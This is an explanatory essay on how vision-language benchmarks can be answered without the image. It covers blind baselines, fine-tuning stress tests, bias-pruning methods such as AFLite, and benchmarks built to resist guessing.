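Suppose a test has 100 counting questions with the options 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the answer to 55 of them is "2". A model that hasn't been trained on the test and spreads its guesses evenly scores 25%. After training on 80 of the questions, it learns to answer "2" and scores about 55% on the other 20. The 30-point gain comes from the pattern in the benchmark's answers. Any questions the model could already answer from pretraining would have raised both scores and cancelled out of the gain.

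The real test uses Qwen2-7B, a small model by current standards. On multiple-choice questions, its score is the probability it assigns to the correct option, and on numerical questions it gets partial credit for close answers. The whole procedure takes about 36 minutes on one graphics processor for VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions. The last column below gives the blind accuracy of GPT-4o, a much larger model, without such training.

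| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B, untrained | After training on the other folds | Gain | GPT-4o, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | 34.0 (multiple choice only) |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU (multiple choice) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | not tested |

The model learned a lot from VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, which build their questions from templates. It learned almost nothing from MMMU, where its gain was −0.7 points, although the gain would be 5.4 points if only the model's top choice counted. Yet GPT-4o answered over half of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the image, so it must have already known most of those answers. Blind scores on MMMU also rise with the size of the language model, while those on VSI-Bench stay flat, as one would expect if only the MMMU scores depend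 on knowledge.

Asadi and colleagues report that just naming the dataset in the prompt raised accuracy significantly. They suspect that models have learned patterns from public training sets and seen some leaked test questions. The subtraction can't separate this kind of memory from general knowledge.

MMStar serves as a control because its designers chose questions that need the image. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2-7B scored about the same on MMStar (24.2) as on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5). Fine-tuning added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench. A blind test without fine-tuning would have made the two benchmarks look equally resistant to shortcuts.

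The exact gains are less certain than the ranking. On CV-Bench, the untrained model often replied with a word instead of an option letter. Brown and colleagues gave those replies the score expected from a random guess. Marking them wrong would have raised the gain to 18.4 points, partly because the model learned to format its answers during training. Repeated runs gave gains of 13 to 18 points. On VSI-Bench, several questions can be about the same room, so training on some might help the model answer the others. Keeping all the questions about a room in one fold lowered the gain only slightly, to 17.0 points.

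Developers can benefit from these patterns without having the test questions, because training questions made from the same templates contain them too. Brown and colleagues made 10,000 such questions about other rooms and used them to fine-tune the video model LLaVA-Video-7B. Its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 without it. The first figure alone could therefore mislead readers into thinking that the model had learned a great deal about space.

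In a more extreme case, Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with three billion parameters on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On the held-out test, it beat every leading model they compared it with and exceeded the radiologists' average by more than 10%.

### Removing the most guessable questions

The stress test also gives each question *x* a bias score, *s*(*x*), which is the model's score on that question after training only on the other folds. The untrained model's score on the same question is *s*₀(*x*). A high *s*(*x*) means that a model can answer the question without the picture, for whatever reason, and a high *s*(*x*) − *s*₀(*x*) means that training on the other questions helps it do so.

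Brown and colleagues use these scores in a procedure called Iterative Bias Pruning. It removes a batch of the highest-scoring questions, reruns the stress test on the rest, and repeats until it reaches a set limit or no remaining question scores above a threshold. The procedure reruns the test because each removal changes the patterns in the remaining questions. Suppose that 25 of the 100 counting questions in the earlier example have the answer "3". Removing 40 of the 55 questions with the answer "2" leaves only 15, so the best guess becomes "3".

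This is a form of adversarial filtering, in which designers build a test using a model that exploits shortcuts to show which items need changing. Early versions replaced wrong answers that a classifier could reject too easily. AFLite, which *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced for a set of commonsense problems, removes whole questions instead. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) describes the method in detail. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data. It scores each question's predictability as the share of correct answers from the classifiers that weren't trained on it. It then removes the most predictable questions and repeats the process.

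Le Bras and colleagues applied AFLite to SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which a model must judge whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Accuracy fell from 92% to 62%. That alone proves little, since removing the examples a model answers most easily will lower its score on any test. Their results on other data are better evidence. They trained one model on all of SNLI, one on a filtered third of it and one on a random third, then tested all three on pairs designed to make a model fail if it only matches words. The model trained on the filtered third scored 94.1%, compared with 88.4% for the full set and 56.6% for the random third. On several other tests, though, filtering made little difference or gave slightly worse results.

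AFLite's classifiers usually receive the whole question, so the method can also discard questions that are easy but contain no shortcut. The stress test's model receives only the text, so any question it reliably gets right can be answered without the picture.

### What pruning VSI-Bench cost

The pruned version that Brown and colleagues released, VSI-Bench-Debiased, came from filters they wrote by hand for each type of question, not from the automatic procedure. The filters removed questions whose answers were close to what simple statistics would predict, such as an object of nearly average size for its kind. These are the scores of the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, with the last row calculated from the other two:

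| Questions | Number | With the video | Blind | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5,130 | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Kept | 2,362 | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |
| Removed | 2,768 | 64.3 | 55.5 | 8.8 |

Removing the same number of questions at random left the difference at 12.4 on average, so the widening depends on which questions are removed. The automatic procedure did less well, reaching 14.1 to 14.7 when it removed 54% of the questions. A lighter run that removed 19.5% left the difference unchanged. On MMMU, where the stress test had found almost nothing to learn, pruning had about the same effect as random removal.

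The gap between scores with and without the video will widen somewhat whenever the filters work. The video can't raise the score on a question that the blind model gets right, so removing such questions increases the video's average benefit on the rest. The comparison with random removal therefore confirms that the filters found guessable questions, but doesn't establish that the remaining ones are good tests of spatial reasoning. The effect also varied between models. The gap grew by 6.8 points for one other model trained for spatial reasoning and by 2.2 or less for four others, but shrank by 0.5 for a fifth.

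Filtering removed 54% of the benchmark, including many questions on which the video helped. It also changed what the benchmark covers, removing 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Pruning can also create new patterns. If it removes too many questions with the answer "2", a model can score higher by avoiding "2", much as some methods scored higher on VQA-CP by avoiding the usual answers. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say they didn't rerun the stress test on the pruned set.

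Which questions are picked for removal also depends on the auditing model. As a faster alternative to the language model, Brown and colleagues used a random forest, a statistical method that works from features such as the average size of each kind of object. The language model picked 200 questions for removal and the forest picked 1,000, but only 68 were on both lists, compared with about 39 expected by chance.

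Revising a benchmark may keep more of it than discarding half the questions. The dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90.4 cm in their longest dimension, with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm, so a model can estimate their size without the video. Ceiling lights vary much more, averaging 71.8 cm with a standard deviation of 55.8 cm. A designer can ask about objects whose sizes vary, or film more varied examples.

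Filtering on a larger scale has changed scores much more than rankings. Yuan and colleagues removed 40.7% of 23,250 questions because models could answer them from the text alone, then removed others that were too easy or faulty. The average score of 27 models fell from 72.9% to 40.3% on expert knowledge, but only from 31.1% to 22.5% on visual logic, the category closest to matrix puzzles. The order of the models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.98 between the rankings before and after filtering. Shortcuts may therefore make models in general look much more capable than they are, while leaving a benchmark usable for comparing them.

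### Tests that leave little to guess

Designers can also try to make guessing useless from the start. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents ActiveVision, 85 puzzles that require looking back at a picture repeatedly. Solvers must, for example, count the separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph, or follow a tangled rope and list the labels along it. A program generates random curves, shapes and positions that no short description could capture, and an image generator turns the resulting drawing into a photorealistic image. The correct answers are spread evenly over a wide range, so no single answer is a good guess.

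As a control, the researchers gave GPT-5.5 the 85 questions without the images, using only its lowest reasoning setting. It solved 2, the same number as with the images at that setting. With the images and its highest setting, it solved 9, the best result among the six models compared in July 2026, while three people averaged 96.1%. The control doesn't show how many of those nine the model could have guessed without the images if it had reasoned more. This hardly matters while scores are so low, since nine would be a poor result even if the model had used the images to solve them all. It will matter more when models do well, and a stress test with many more puzzles from the same program would then be worthwhile.

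Models did better when they could write and run code. Claude Fable 5 solved 43 of the 85 this way. On a puzzle about counting the enclosed regions in a network of lines, GPT-5.5 didn't count regions at all. It used a formula of Euler's for connected drawings:

regions = lines − junctions + 1.

It misread the picture and got 67 − 56 + 1 = 12, when the true counts give 77 − 68 + 1 = 10. The formula holds for every such drawing, so using it isn't a shortcut, but it lets a solver find a property of the whole picture by counting small parts one at a time.

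That possibility complicates the case for TopoPerception, which Zhou, Zheng and Zhao (2025) describe as free of shortcuts. Its questions concern topology, meaning features that survive stretching and bending, such as whether two parts are connected or how many holes there are. The wording and the five options are the same for every picture. Three of the options are correct equally often and the other two never are, so a model can't average more than 33.3% without seeing the picture.

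After ruling out the text, the researchers turned to shortcuts in the picture. A model can distinguish a circle from a square using a short stretch of the outline, but they argue that topology depends on the whole image rather than local features. They took their pictures from their earlier study of "shortcut hull learning", which also addressed data bias and reliable evaluation.

Seven models from 2024 and 2025 scored between 12.0% and 33.3% on the easiest level. OpenAI's o3 scored lowest, below the 20% expected from random guessing, because it disproportionately chose an option that is never correct. Each model also chose its answers in nearly the same proportions whichever kind of picture it was given. This suggests that the pictures had almost no influence on the answers, and it is better evidence of that than the low scores are.

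The results don't confirm that the benchmark is free of shortcuts, though, because the models that failed may have missed one. Solvers can sometimes work out topological properties from local counts, as Euler's formula shows. A better check would be to train a network that sees only small patches of each picture and test whether it scores above 33.3%.

### Shortcuts that a blind test misses

A benchmark can pass the blind test even if its pictures contain a shortcut. For example, every picture could contain a cube and a sphere, with half the questions asking whether the cube is to the left of the sphere and half asking whether it is to the right. If "yes" and "no" are equally common for both questions, a model that can't see the picture scores 50%. But if the benchmark's makers lit the scene brightly when the answer was "yes" and dimly when it was "no", a model that can see the picture could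 score 100% by checking the lighting, without knowing left from right.

Hiding the question instead of the picture would expose this flaw. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which presents a benchmark in Polish, includes that check. But a slightly more complicated accident would pass both tests. Suppose half the questions say "cube" and half say "block", and the answers follow this pattern:

| | Bright picture | Dim picture |
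|---|---|---|
| Question says "cube" | yes | no |
| Question says "block" | no | yes |

Each row and each column contains one "yes" and one "no", so neither the wording nor the lighting alone helps predict the answer, but together they always give it. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built a dataset on this principle in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by adding code words to both sentences of each SNLI pair.

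They also found a natural case. A model that saw only the second sentence of each pair got 70.1% right. Adding a single noun from the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, so the model solved about 15% of the pairs it had been getting wrong. In one of them, the second sentence is "The young boy is crying" and the extra word is "camera". People in the training sentences tend to smile at cameras, so the model could guess that the two sentences contradicted each other. Brown and colleagues note that the stress test has the same limitation, because it can't detect a pattern that involves the hidden picture.

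A failed blind test also doesn't show that a particular model uses a shortcut. On the 100 counting questions, one model might always say "2" and score 55%, while another actually counts and gets 90% right, whether or not the answer is 2. The 45 questions with other answers would distinguish the two models, because the first would get all of them wrong.

In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) ran a test of this kind on SNLI. They chose sentence pairs that simple models could get right, mostly from cues in the second sentence, and rewrote the first sentence so that the correct answer changed. For example, the second sentence "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a first sentence that puts her in a lush green field, but follows from one that puts her in the Sahara. A model that ignored the first sentence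 would keep giving the old answer and fail.

The model they tested had been trained on the ordinary, flawed data, yet it got between 76% and 90% right on five of the six kinds of change. On the sixth, where the second sentence was only possible before the change but followed from the first after it, the model got 42%. Srikanth and Rudinger overlook this exception when they write that accuracy was consistently above 70%. But the other results are strong evidence that the model used both sentences most of the time, even though it could have done well on the data using only one.

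The equivalent for pictures is to keep the question and swap in a picture that changes the answer, as Goyal and colleagues did with pairs of photographs. A model that changes its answer correctly must be using something in the picture, although in the cube and sphere example it could still be using the lighting.
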